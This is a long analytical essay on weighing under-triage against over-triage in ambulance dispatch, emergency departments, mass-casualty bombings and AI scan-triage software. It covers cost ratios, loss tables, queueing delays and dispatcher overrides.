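Each emergency caught counts as one, and each false alarm subtracts a fraction of one. Labelling nobody urgent always scores zero. Here are the Quebec figures per 1,000 calls, for the province's own response table, the standard one, and a rule of sending everyone an urgent response:

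| Ratio (miss : false alarm) | Local table | Standard table | Everyone urgent | Nobody urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −407 | −355 | −594 | 0 |
| 4:1 | 42 | 48 | 3 | 0 |
| 9:1 | 125 | 123 | 114 | 0 |
| 19:1 | 160 | 154 | 161 | 0 |

A different policy is best in each row. The local table is better than the standard one once a miss counts as much as about seven false alarms, and sending everyone an urgent response is better than both once it counts as much as about 18.

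For a classifier that gives probabilities, the analyst also sets the cutoff to match each ratio before counting, then plots the results as a curve. If one classifier's curve is highest at every ratio that people in the service would defend, they can choose that classifier without agreeing on a ratio.

On its own, Bakidou and colleagues' model cut under-triage from 56.0% to 5.0% but raised over-triage from 30.6% to 61.0%. Since about a quarter of the patients were severely injured, this meant fewer than two extra unnecessary trips to a trauma centre for each additional severely injured patient sent there. Anyone who thinks missing a severe injury is at least twice as bad as an unnecessary trip should prefer the model, provided the trauma centres can take the extra patients.

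Bakidou and colleagues also report that combining the model with current practice gives 2.7% under-triage and 19.7% over-triage, which would be better however the two errors are weighted. These figures seem to count an error only when the model and current practice were both wrong. In real use, when the two disagree, someone has to choose without knowing which is right. Sending every patient whom either would send could keep under-triage at 2.7%, but over-triage would be at least 61%.

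### "When in doubt, label upward"

Dispatchers and nurses often hear this advice, and it needs four premises:

1. A missed emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary urgent response.
2. Even a small chance of an emergency therefore justifies an urgent label.
3. The classifier is in doubt about the cases that have at least that chance.
4. An unnecessary urgent response costs no more when many other cases already have one.

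The first premise has some support. In *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, 19% of under-triaged patients died within 30 days, compared with 16% of those triaged correctly. Adjusted for injury severity, their odds of death were 2.34 times as high. But none of the few under-triaged patients in the German study *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* died. Neither result establishes whether the ratio of the two errors' costs is 5 to 1 or 50 to 1. The second premise follows from the first by the threshold formula, but what counts as "small" depends on that ratio.

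*EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* casts doubt on the third premise. Dispatchers in the Oslo region gave top priority to 1,441 of 1,616 patients with minor injuries, an over-triage rate of 89%, but to only 872 of 1,028 patients with severe injuries, or 85%. Assigning the same number of top priorities at random would have caught about 87% of the severely injured.

The dispatchers were probably better than that. The trauma registry leaves out most minor injuries without a call-out, so it is missing many callers whom dispatchers correctly gave a low priority, and this inflates the 89%. The researchers also excluded patients with moderate injuries, about a fifth of the total, from these rates.

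Still, a general habit of caution wouldn't fix the pattern of misses. Half of the over-triaged patients had been in transport accidents. Of the 156 severely injured patients given a low priority, 53% were over 66 and 51% had fallen from a low height. Women had 81% higher odds of being missed than men with similar injuries and circumstances. Dispatchers seem to have been much more cautious about crashes than about older women who had fallen from a low height. Telling them to choose the higher priority when in doubt would only lead to more urgent responses to crashes, unless they also learned to consider that a low fall might have caused a severe injury.

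### Bombings, and what over-triage did to the badly hurt

The fourth premise fails most obviously when casualties outnumber the people who can treat them. *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988) reviewed 220 bombings and reported that deaths among the critically injured rose linearly with over-triage, the share of survivors sent for immediate care who weren't critically injured. *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) repeated the comparison for ten bombings or groups of bombings. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 80% and deaths among the critically injured ranged from none to 37%, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two.

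Frykberg explains that a crowd of lightly injured people slows staff in finding the few who are dying. He accepts that over-triage is mainly a problem of money and logistics on an ordinary day, when trauma centres tolerate a rate of about 50% to avoid missing serious injuries. But he argues that in a disaster it can be as deadly as under-triage.

The correlation is high, but it is based on 37 deaths among 294 critically injured people. Two of the ten data points are bombings in which one critically injured person died, out of three at Cu Chi in Vietnam and four at the Old Bailey in London, so one more survivor would have reduced either death rate to zero.

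Isolation may also raise both figures. After the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, survivors had to travel long distances for treatment, so evacuating people with minor injuries was unavoidable. Rescuers took more than six hours to reach and treat six of the seven survivors who later died. Frykberg says that accurate triage matters less in such isolated places. But isolation can't fully explain the correlation, because it is still 0.90 without Beirut and Cu Chi.

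A looser definition of "critically injured" could produce the same pattern. It would count some over-triaged patients as correctly triaged and add people who were unlikely to die, lowering both the over-triage rate and the death rate. The three entries with the largest share of survivors counted as critical (27% to 34%) do have low death rates (0% to 10%) and below-average over-triage.

Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, used a simulation to test whether over-triage increases deaths. They found that more over-triage could raise deaths, lower them or do both at different points, depending on its cause. For example, if staff label more people critical to avoid missing anyone, over-triage rises, but they also catch more of the people who are dying. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity affected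 deaths more than the over-triage rate did.

Frykberg and three other surgeons answered in a commentary with the same main title and the subtitle "The Evidence Says 'Yes'" (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008). They objected that the simulated patients arrived in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens, and that the model tied each treatment bay to an operating theatre although few real casualties need surgery. They conceded that over-triage had done less harm in recent urban disasters, for reasons that were unclear. Hupert and colleagues replied that their model did link over-triage to deaths when the number of non-critical patients rose, but that the relationship was not linear.

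The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect lightly injured patients to cause additional deaths once a hospital has too few bays and staff, but neither can say where that point lies. The bombing data are good enough to reject the idea that over-triage is always harmless, but not to calculate when it becomes harmful.

### A threshold that is right at noon and wrong at midnight

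An ordinary ambulance service can reach the same point on a busy night. Suppose a missed emergency costs 19 units and an unnecessary siren costs 1, for fuel and the risk of a crash. The service should then use the siren when the chance that a call is urgent exceeds 5%. If only one ambulance is free, suppose there is also a 20% chance that sending it unnecessarily will delay the response to a real emergency, which does as much harm as a miss. The expected cost of an unnecessary siren rises to 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, and the threshold rises to 4.8 / 23.8, or about 20%. A caller with a 10% chance of being urgent should therefore get the siren when several ambulances are free, but not when only one is.

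Under-triage can also become more harmful. If a low priority means a wait of two hours instead of 20 minutes, C_under might double to 38, which brings the midnight threshold back down to about 11%. An agency therefore needs to know what happens to low-priority patients at busy times before it decides to raise the threshold. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* notes that over-triage is a particular burden on hospitals outside regular working hours, when fewer staff are available.

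A threshold fixed at design time reflects the load its designers expected. One solution is to let the label describe the patient's risk and change which response each label triggers according to how many ambulances are free. Once every ambulance is out, the order of the queue matters more than the threshold, and a classifier that has labelled everyone urgent doesn't help the dispatcher decide which patient to send the next ambulance to.

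### Can these harms share a scale?

Money, pain, crash risk and loss of life are different kinds of thing, and combining them into a single figure hides that. A critic may therefore say that no number of wasted journeys equals a death. Nixon and colleagues accept that combining them is difficult and suggest considering each kind separately. For the woman with bacteria in her urine, they ask whether under-treating is 16 times as bad as over-treating for her health, then for public health, then financially. All three answers favour waiting, so there is no need to combine them.

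This works less well when the answers conflict, which is when people most need help. Nixon and colleagues then advise weighing which costs matter most, which again relies on a common scale, though a less precise one. A better reply to the critic is that the service must send something, and any cutoff it picks will trade one harm against the other. The implied ratio lets people see that trade and object to it, even though it doesn't prove that the committee had a common scale in mind.

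Another objection is that the harms fall on different people. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient's own values move the threshold. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 1% of patients and cuts the risk of death from the disease from 10% to 5%. A patient who minds both outcomes equally should accept treatment once the disease is at least 20% likely, and one who minds the treatment's harm twice as much should accept it only at 40% or more. That patient bears both risks, but in dispatch one caller gains from a siren response and a stranger may wait longer because of it, so neither person's preferences can settle the ratio between the two harms for both.

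One answer is that residents don't know in advance which kind of error will affect them, so before any emergency they would want the policy with the least expected harm. That is persuasive only if everyone has similar chances of suffering each error, and the Norwegian figures suggest otherwise: old people are more likely to be missed, and young people in car crashes are more likely to get an unnecessary emergency response. A service can use the same ratio for everyone and still check who bears the errors, since an unfair pattern may come from poor recognition of certain patients rather than from the ratio.

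### Who chooses the ratio

Usually nobody openly chooses how to weigh the two kinds of error. In ambulance dispatch, a local agency or a provincial committee sets the balance indirectly by deciding which codes get a siren. Trauma services take their target error rates from professional bodies, and the review *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* still describes 50% over-triage as acceptable in mass casualty incidents, where Frykberg thought it dangerous.

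Whoever trains an AI classifier, writes its prompt or sets its default cutoff partly decides how to weigh the two kinds of error. The psychiatric chatbots differed mainly in their cutoffs, so an agency that switches suppliers could change its ratio between the two kinds of error without any committee voting on the change.

One way to weigh the two errors is to ask people directly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explores estimating clinicians' thresholds by asking them to weigh the harms intuitively. A dispatch agency could ask its medical director and members of the public how many unnecessary siren responses they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, first for a quiet afternoon and then for a night with only one ambulance left. It could then compare their answers with the ratio its response table already implies.

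## How a wrong label becomes a wrong outcome

A cost ratio compares the harm of one kind of error with another. What a classifier's errors cost a whole service also depends on how often it makes each one, and on the response that each wrong label selects. One formula combines all of this:

expected loss per case = the sum, over every true category i and every label j, of (share of cases in i) × (chance that a case in i is labelled j) × (loss when a case in i receives the response for j)

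Take an invented ambulance service with 1,000 calls, of which 50 are critical, 250 urgent and 700 routine. Its classifier gets 800 of them right:

| True category | Labelled critical | Labelled urgent | Labelled routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Urgent | 25 | 190 | 35 |
| Routine | 10 | 120 | 570 |

The service sends an advanced crew with the siren for a critical label, an advanced crew without the siren for an urgent label, and a basic crew without the siren for a routine label. The next table gives the average loss per patient, in arbitrary units, compared with the best response that patient could have had. The table includes phone advice, which the service doesn't use yet.

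| True category | Advanced crew, siren | Advanced crew, no siren | Basic crew, no siren | Phone advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Urgent | 4 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Routine | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Critical patients make up 5% of calls. The classifier labels 16% of them urgent, and each of these errors loses 30 units. They add 0.05 × 0.16 × 30 = 0.24 units of loss per call, or 240 per 1,000 calls. The total across all nine combinations of true condition and label is 2,270 units per 1,000 calls.

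### Changing only the response table

Suppose the service uses the siren for urgent labels too. Confusing critical with urgent now adds nothing to the total, because both labels bring the same response. But the 120 routine patients with an urgent label also get a siren, and so do all the urgent patients who didn't need one. The total rises to 3,050, even though the labels haven't changed.

Now suppose the service keeps its original response for urgent labels but gives phone advice for routine ones. This frees the ambulances that 570 routine patients would have used. It also means that 35 urgent patients get no ambulance at all, and each of them loses 40 units instead of 10. Their labels are wrong by only one level, but that level now separates an advanced crew from a phone call. The total is 3,030. (Real calls show the same dependence: in Quebec, the same codes missed far more urgent patients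 under one response table than under another.)

### The loss that perfect labels would leave

The loss table assigns a loss of 2 units to an urgent patient who gets the response meant for urgent patients, because the category includes patients with different needs. Suppose 50 of the 250 urgent patients need the siren and would lose 10 units each without it, while the other 200 would lose 5 units each with it. The average loss is then 2 units without the siren and 4 with it. The service has to pick one response for all 250, so either choice leaves some patients with a loss.

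We can therefore split the total. *Protocol loss* is what would remain if every label were right, and *label loss* is the rest.

| Response table | Total loss | Protocol loss | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,270 | 1,450 | 820 |
| Siren for urgent labels too | 3,050 | 1,950 | 1,100 |
| Phone advice for routine labels | 3,030 | 750 | 2,280 |

A perfect classifier would remove only 36% of the loss under the original table. Phone advice would be the best policy by far if the labels were always right, but with this classifier it is a third worse than the original table. A committee that assumes the labels are correct when it writes its response table could easily choose phone advice.

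The split treats mislabelled patients as typical of their category, which they may not be. If the 25 urgent patients labelled critical are all among the 50 who needed the siren, those errors helped them. If the 35 labelled routine are the mildest of the urgent patients, 10 units each is too much. A service would have to examine its mislabelled cases to find out whether they are typical.

### Equal accuracy, unequal loss

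Two other classifiers, the first cautious and the second lax, also get 800 of the 1,000 calls right. Each cell gives the number of patients labelled critical, urgent and routine, in that order.

| True category | Cautious | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 48 / 2 / 0 | 30 / 12 / 8 |
| Urgent | 20 / 225 / 5 | 5 / 120 / 125 |
| Routine | 3 / 170 / 527 | 0 / 50 / 650 |

Here is the total loss for all three classifiers:

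| Classifier | Basic crew for routine labels | Phone advice for routine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,270 | 3,030 |
| Cautious | 1,768 | 1,391 |
| Lax | 3,250 | 7,470 |

If callers labelled mild get only phone advice, the lax classifier causes more than five times the loss of the cautious one, even though the two are equally accurate. If those callers get a basic ambulance crew instead, the lax classifier causes less than twice the loss, because sending everyone an ambulance limits the damage when a serious case is labelled mild.

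The best response table also depends on the classifier. Phone advice reduces the loss for the cautious classifier and raises it for the other two. A service that replaces its classifier should therefore recheck its response table, even if the new classifier is as accurate as the old one.

### What the delay studies can tell us

The entries in a real loss table have to be the harm that the wrong response causes, which is hard to measure from patient records. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* covers 96,071 visits in Brazil and reports that under-triaged patients had more hospital admissions and critical outcomes. But doctors decided at the end of each visit, when they already knew the outcome, whether the patient had been under-triaged. Sicker patients would have worse outcomes even if their label had made no difference to their care.

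*Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to better measure the effects of wrong triage labels. It used the same 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments as their 2023 study of triage accuracy, and adjusted for differences between patients. Under-triaged patients with a serious condition got care 8 minutes later than similar patients with the right label. Kaiser Permanente says the study found no increased risk of death.

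Over-triage also delayed the over-triaged patients themselves. Low-acuity patients whose label was too urgent waited 3 minutes longer for care and spent 42 minutes longer in the department than those labeled correctly. Kaiser Permanente's figure for over-triaged children is 36 minutes. A more urgent label may slow care because departments often have a separate team for minor problems, and a patient with a sore wrist and a level 3 label may never reach it.

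These small delays and the reassuring mortality result don't establish that under-triage is harmless. An average delay of 8 minutes could mean that nine patients in ten had no delay and the tenth waited an extra 80 minutes. The under-triaged patients had more chronic illness, more high-risk medication and more recent medical care than the correctly triaged ones. Statistical adjustment can account for what is in the records, but not for how ill someone looked on arrival. The correctly triaged group includes people who arrived visibly dying, many of whom would have died however quickly staff treated them. Their deaths raise that group's mortality, which could hide deaths that under-triage caused.

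Another bias could exaggerate the delay. Some of the under-triaged patients may have become critical only after triage, so part of their measured delay would be time before they needed the treatment.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, avoided some of these problems by comparing patients with the same diagnosis. They studied 915 patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), 480 with an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and 4,534 with a type of heart attack that an electrocardiogram, or ECG, can show. These are the adjusted times from arrival, in minutes:

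| | Under-triaged | Correctly triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed: scan ordered | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Brain bleed: blood pressure drug ordered | 118.3 | 85.0 |
| Aortic dissection: scan ordered | 46.1 | 37.2 |
| Aortic dissection: beta-blocker ordered | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Aortic dissection: patient leaves the department | 359 | 295 |

(The paper's summary swaps the drug delays for the two conditions.)

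The dissection figures are the most worrying. The paper cites estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients with a tear near the heart die in each hour after symptoms begin. If those rates applied throughout the 64 extra minutes, under-triage would cause one death for every 50 to 190 patients. This estimate is probably too high, since not every tear is near the heart and many of these patients got a drug while they waited. For brain bleeds, the scan came only 2.4 minutes later, and doctors have limited evidence about how much lowering blood pressure early helps.

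Confounding is a problem here too, because a patient without the usual symptom is harder for both the nurse to triage and the doctor to diagnose. Only 48% of the dissection patients came in with chest pain, and only 46% of those with a brain bleed came in with a headache, so some of the delay would have happened even with the right label. Sax and colleagues adjusted for these two symptoms, but not for everything else that can make a case confusing. Their data also omit anyone who died before a doctor made the diagnosis.

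Nurses under-triaged 16% of the heart attack patients by giving them a middle-priority level, but the time to an ECG differed by less than a minute between these patients and those triaged correctly. The median time to the ECG order was under 5 minutes in both groups. The wrong label caused little delay because nurses in all 21 departments started a rapid ECG for any suspected heart attack, whatever the triage level, without waiting for a doctor.

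### An early label can steer the doctor

A wrong label can also affect what a doctor thinks is wrong with the patient. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by people who were short of breath and already had heart failure. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs, which needs different treatment. Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and was more general, such as "shortness of breath", in the rest.

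All the patients had heart failure, so the note told the doctor nothing about the diagnosis that wasn't already in the record. After adjustment for the patient's condition and for which doctor was on duty, the results were:

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Time to the test, if tested | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
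| Clot found during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors looked for clots about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure, yet clots turned out to be about as common in those patients as in the others. Ly and colleagues conclude that the doctors may have anchored on the note, giving too much weight to the first thing they read, and that this delayed some diagnoses.

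The study can't rule out other explanations. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may also tell the doctor, in which case the patient and not the note influenced the doctor. The nurse may also have seen swollen legs that the records don't show. The 30-day result is imprecise too. The true rate of clots could be about a fifth lower in the group whose notes mentioned heart failure, which might justify somewhat less testing, though probably not a third less. The difference in clots found during the visit is based on very few patients, roughly 2 where the other group's rate would predict 11.

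"Anchoring" may also not be the right word. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes an anchor as something that shifts people's judgment even when it's irrelevant, such as a random number, but heart failure is relevant to a breathless patient. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed with two critics that earlier research had used numerical anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful.

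If a wrong label makes a doctor less likely to order the right test, the loss table should count more than the delay. A service that assumes the doctor will correct the label by examining the patient afresh would underestimate this loss. Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a diagnosis, which is the opposite of what an AI does when it writes "likely heart failure" at the top of the record.

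### False alarms ahead of emergencies

The formula assumes that a patient's loss depends only on that patient's own label, which is not true in a queue. Suppose one doctor spends 10 minutes on each patient, and a correctly labelled critical patient arrives behind three routine patients who were wrongly labelled critical. The critical patient waits 30 minutes, but the confusion matrix records this patient as correctly classified, so the harm doesn't appear in the patient's row.

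Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have worked out such effects for software that reads scans and moves suspicious ones to the front of a radiologist's queue. The model in Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, can be checked by hand in its simplest form. One radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average, scans arrive at random, and there is enough work to fill 80% of the radiologist's time. Without the software, the average wait is:

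reading time × busy share / (1 − busy share) = 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes

Now suppose that 10% of scans show the disease, and that the software flags 95% of those and 12% of the others. It flags 20.3% of all scans, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. The radiologist interrupts other work for a flagged scan, so flagged scans compete only with each other. They take up 0.8 × 20.3% = 16.2% of the radiologist's time, and the same formula gives them an average wait of 10 × 0.162 / 0.838 = 1.9 minutes. Unflagged scans wait 50 minutes. Patients with the disease wait 4 minutes on average, counting the 5% whom the software missed, so they save about 36 minutes. (Elsewhere the paper puts the saving at about an hour in almost identical conditions, which can't be right when the original wait was only 40 minutes.)

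The formulas also give the waits for software with more or fewer false alarms:

| Healthy scans flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Average wait with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 40 min | 40 min |
| 0% | 0.8 min | 44 min | 3 min |
| 12% | 1.9 min | 50 min | 4 min |
| 50% | 7.7 min | 79 min | 11 min |
| 88% | 24 min | 162 min | 31 min |

The average wait over all patients is 40 minutes in every row. The software doesn't make the radiologist any faster, so any time one patient saves is added to other patients' waits. False alarms delay flagged emergencies a little and missed ones much more. A patient whose disease the software misses waits 10 minutes longer than before if it flags 12% of healthy scans, and 39 minutes longer if it flags half. Under-triage and over-triage therefore make each other worse, which a fixed loss table can't represent.

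Patients whose condition the software doesn't look for are in the same position as those it misses. The FDA has cleared more than 87 of these devices, and most look for one condition. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a queue of brain scans in which software could flag a blocked artery but not bleeding under the skull. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, patients with a bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, their delay grew to about 50 minutes.

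In the simulations, some patients also benefited from wrong labels. Software designed to detect one type of bleed sometimes flagged scans showing another type, and those patients were seen sooner as a result. No hospital data yet confirm the simulation results for several conditions at once.

Some evidence for a single condition comes from a working hospital. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared 11,252 chest scans from before and after the University of Chicago began using software that flags lung clots. During working hours, the average time to a report for patients with a clot fell by 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6), from 68.9 to 46.7. At nights and weekends, when fewer scans arrived, it fell by 2.8 minutes, which could easily have been due to chance. The queueing model had predicted reductions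 of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes.

The match is encouraging, but it depends on a guess that three radiologists were available. The hospital's records didn't show the number, and staff said three or four. With four, the model would have predicted almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also excluded about a third of the original scans because their recorded times were impossible, and they didn't report how much longer other patients waited.

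Anyone choosing between classifiers for a queue should test them in a model of that queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) proposes a procedure that does this and selects a classifier by the congestion its mistakes cause. Its example is online comment moderation, where a wrongly prioritised comment also delays the others.

### Where an error can still be caught

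A label that is too mild doesn't always lead to a bad outcome, because several people usually see the patient afterwards. An ambulance crew can notice that a "routine" patient is grey and sweating, and call for help. A nurse can recheck the waiting room for patients who have got worse. Eventually a doctor examines the patient.

Suppose a phone classifier gives 100 emergencies too mild a label. The crew recognises 70% of them, a triage nurse recognises half of those the crew missed, and a doctor recognises 80% of those still left. Three emergencies go unrecognised. These rates are invented, but they make it possible to compare changes:

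| Change | Unrecognised emergencies |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| No triage nurse | 6 |
| No ambulance crew | 10 |
| The label influences the doctor, who recognises 60% instead of 80% | 6 |

In this example, having a doctor who trusts the label too much does as much harm as removing the nurse. A patient whose condition the crew recognises at the door is also harmed far less than one whose condition a doctor recognises two hours later.

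Some responses remove a check that could have caught the wrong label. Phone advice frees an ambulance, but then no crew sees the patient, and a patient who stays at home as advised may not see a nurse or doctor either. This is one reason to put such a high loss on phone advice for a critical patient. It is also why a service can't judge automatic call diversion by the classifier's accuracy alone. If a dispatcher used to listen to each call before diverting it, the old error rate for diverted calls already included the dispatcher's corrections, which automatic diversion would remove.

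Automating triage inside a hospital has a similar effect. A triage nurse assigns levels, but is also a trained person in the same room as the patients. A tablet at the entrance might assign levels just as accurately, with the same confusion matrix, but the hospital would lose the person who might have noticed twenty minutes later that a waiting patient had become confused. Having the nurse reassess waiting patients would keep that safeguard, but it would save less of the nurse's time than one would expect from comparing accuracy alone.

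The rapid ECG is a good model for a check that still works when triage is automated, because it depends on the patient's symptoms and not on the triage level. But Sax and colleagues point out that a first ECG can be inconclusive, in which case the label may matter again. There is also no equally quick test for a brain bleed or a torn aorta, and treating every possible case as urgent would overwhelm the department.

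Before removing a step, a service can measure how many errors the people at that step correct. This requires keeping both the original and corrected labels, and recording who made each change and when. If each correction overwrites the original, the records will make the classifier look more accurate than it is, and the step will look unnecessary.

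## Rigid protocols and the human power to override them

People can correct a wrong label only if their service lets them act on their own judgement. A "rigid" service may be one that has few responses, lets few people depart from them, allows departures in only one direction, or rarely revises its response table.

Ambulance dispatch is rigid in the first three senses and less so in the last. The average agency in 2001 had only about three responses. According to Clawson and Dernocoeur, a dispatcher may always send more than the table lists, but may send less only after learning that the patient or the situation has improved. The codes do get revised, and version 11.0 drew on more than 400 proposals from users and about as many changes from the academy.

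A label can be rigid without the response being rigid, and vice versa. A label is rigid if the same answers always produce it, and a response is rigid if the same label always triggers it. When software assigns the label and an experienced dispatcher then chooses the ambulance, only the label is rigid. When a language model assigns a label that might differ on a second run and software sends the matching crew, only the response is rigid. The second arrangement is worse for callers because the label is inconsistent and nobody can change the response.

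Braunschweiger explains in *Green vs. Yellow* that ProQA, the software version of MPDS, highlights in green the code that fits the caller's answers and in yellow any higher code the dispatcher may choose instead. A dispatcher who wants a stronger response has to pick a higher code, so the override changes the label as well as the response. The new code ends in a zero (10-C-0, for example), which lets a reviewer find the overrides later. Braunschweiger, who trains dispatchers, typically asks classes whether their agency permits such overrides, and the answer is "invariably" no. Many agencies therefore withhold an option that the textbook says dispatchers always have.

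### The case for following the code

An agency that forbids overrides gives the same response to the same answers on every shift. Both the strengths and the faults of its script therefore affect every shift, though the agency can correct a fault for everyone at once by changing the script. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* gives some idea of how much a script can affect triage. Fifty-three Swedish call-takers each handled 26 simulated calls, half with a script called Medical Index and half with a prototype called RETTS-A. They gave top priority to 82.6% of the cases that needed it with Medical Index and 54.0% with RETTS-A. Part of the gap is probably due to a lower cutoff in Medical Index, since over-triage was also higher with that script (37.9% against 28.6%).

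The best-known evidence against overrides comes from Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007), who examined a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service. In some calls, the dispatcher had raised the software's recommended code from Charlie to Delta. If those dispatchers had sensed a danger that the questions missed, their patients should have turned out sicker than those left at Charlie. The researchers compared the two groups by how often patients had a cardiac arrest and how often paramedics judged them ill enough for an emergency run to hospital, known in London as "blueing in". They made the same comparison for calls raised from Delta to Echo.

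| Comparison | Sign | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to Delta, against left at Charlie | Blued in | 0.89 | 0.34 to 2.33 |
| Raised to Delta, against left at Charlie | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 41.14 |
| Raised to Echo, against Delta | Blued in | 1.17 | 0 to 7.12 |
| Raised to Echo, against Delta | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 70.05 |

If dispatchers raised calls at random, the odds ratio would be about 1. Clawson and colleagues concluded that the study contradicts the belief that dispatchers can accurately tell when a patient needs more than the questions indicate.

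The intervals are too wide to show that dispatchers lack this ability; the study only failed to find it. The raised patients could have had anywhere from about a third to more than twice the odds of an emergency run. The width of the interval in the top row suggests that crews took only about five of the raised patients to hospital under blue lights. No raised patient was in cardiac arrest, but the upper limits of 41 and 70 in those rows mean that there were too few raised calls to learn anything from this.

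The two signs may also miss some of the reasons for an override. Braunschweiger says that a dispatcher should raise a call when the normal crew couldn't adequately assess or care for the patient, whether because of the patient's condition or the circumstances of the call. For example, a dispatcher might send extra people to help with a heavy patient on the fourth floor. If the patient then travelled to hospital without the siren, the override would look pointless in the London data.

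The study also has authors with a stake in the system. Clawson devised it, and four of the five (Clawson, Olola, Scott and Patterson) later signed the letter about Quebec in which Scott and colleagues describe themselves as "the stewards" of MPDS. Their figures may still be right, but a finding that dispatchers should trust the software needs confirmation from people who don't maintain it. Independent evidence on dispatch in general was thin in 2018, when *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, rated the overall evidence as low to very low. Only one of its 18 studies was prospective.

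A more modest argument remains. Nobody has shown here that dispatchers' hunches are accurate, so an agency that allows overrides should check whether its own dispatchers do better than chance.

### Callers who don't fit the cards

In Braunschweiger's example, a caller has a mild headache, which is an Alpha complaint, but also has a condition that makes him lose consciousness soon after such headaches begin. The questions don't cover this condition. A dispatcher who has understood the caller knows he needs a Charlie response but can't send one under a strict policy.

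Other callers fit two cards. Suppose a man with diabetes has fallen, hit his head and become confused. A diabetic patient who isn't alert gets the code 13-C-2, and a head injury patient who isn't alert gets 30-D-3, so the response he gets depends on which card the dispatcher opens. A rule can specify which of these two cards to use first, but nobody can write such a rule for every combination. IAED Journal's *Help! There's Not a Protocol for This* recommends raising anything out of the ordinary with the team leader, which works only if the dispatcher has one.

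A category that contains both safe and unsafe cases is more common and harder to notice. Nicoletta and colleagues found that Quebec's urgent priorities for abdominal pain barely separated the two. Crews judged 10% of the patients with an urgent priority to be urgent, and 7% of those with a non-urgent one. A dispatcher who followed the script perfectly on all 3,967 of those calls could still have learned very little about who needed help quickly.

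Levy, Crowe and colleagues (2024), in *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions*, looked for such categories in 1.7 million calls to eight US ambulance systems. They wanted to know which calls could wait when no ambulance was free. Medical directors or their designees from the eight systems voted on which treatments and diagnoses were time-critical, meaning that minutes mattered. Levy and colleagues then took every combination of card and level with at least 120 calls and applied two tests:

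- It was safe to hold in a queue if crews gave time-critical treatment on under 1% of calls and under 5% of patients had a time-critical outcome in the emergency department.
- It was unsafe to hold if either figure exceeded 10%.

Of 162 combinations, 30 were safe to hold and 72 were unsafe. The levels worked well on average, as 1% of Omega calls and 38% of Echo calls received time-critical treatment. But 7 of the 32 Alpha combinations and 3 of the 17 Omega combinations were unsafe to hold, so a service that held all its low-level calls on a busy night would hold some that it shouldn't.

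Three of those ten are transfers between medical facilities, where somebody is usually already looking after the patient. These are the other seven, with the number of hospital records worked out from the published percentages:

| Card and level | Calls | Time-critical treatment by crew | Time-critical at hospital | Patients with a hospital record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic reaction, Alpha | 3,347 | 7.6% | 36.6% | 910 |
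| Heart problem, Alpha | 1,391 | 0.4% | 20.8% | 452 |
| Citizen assist, Alpha | 1,897 | 2.3% | 10.6% | 774 |
| Fainting, Alpha | 18,725 | 1.5% | 10.2% | 5,690 |
| Cardiac arrest or death, Omega | 745 | 6.2% | 46.7% | 15 |
| Allergic reaction, Omega | 649 | 1.4% | 17.6% | 74 |
| Bleeding, Omega | 362 | 2.5% | 12.1% | 33 |

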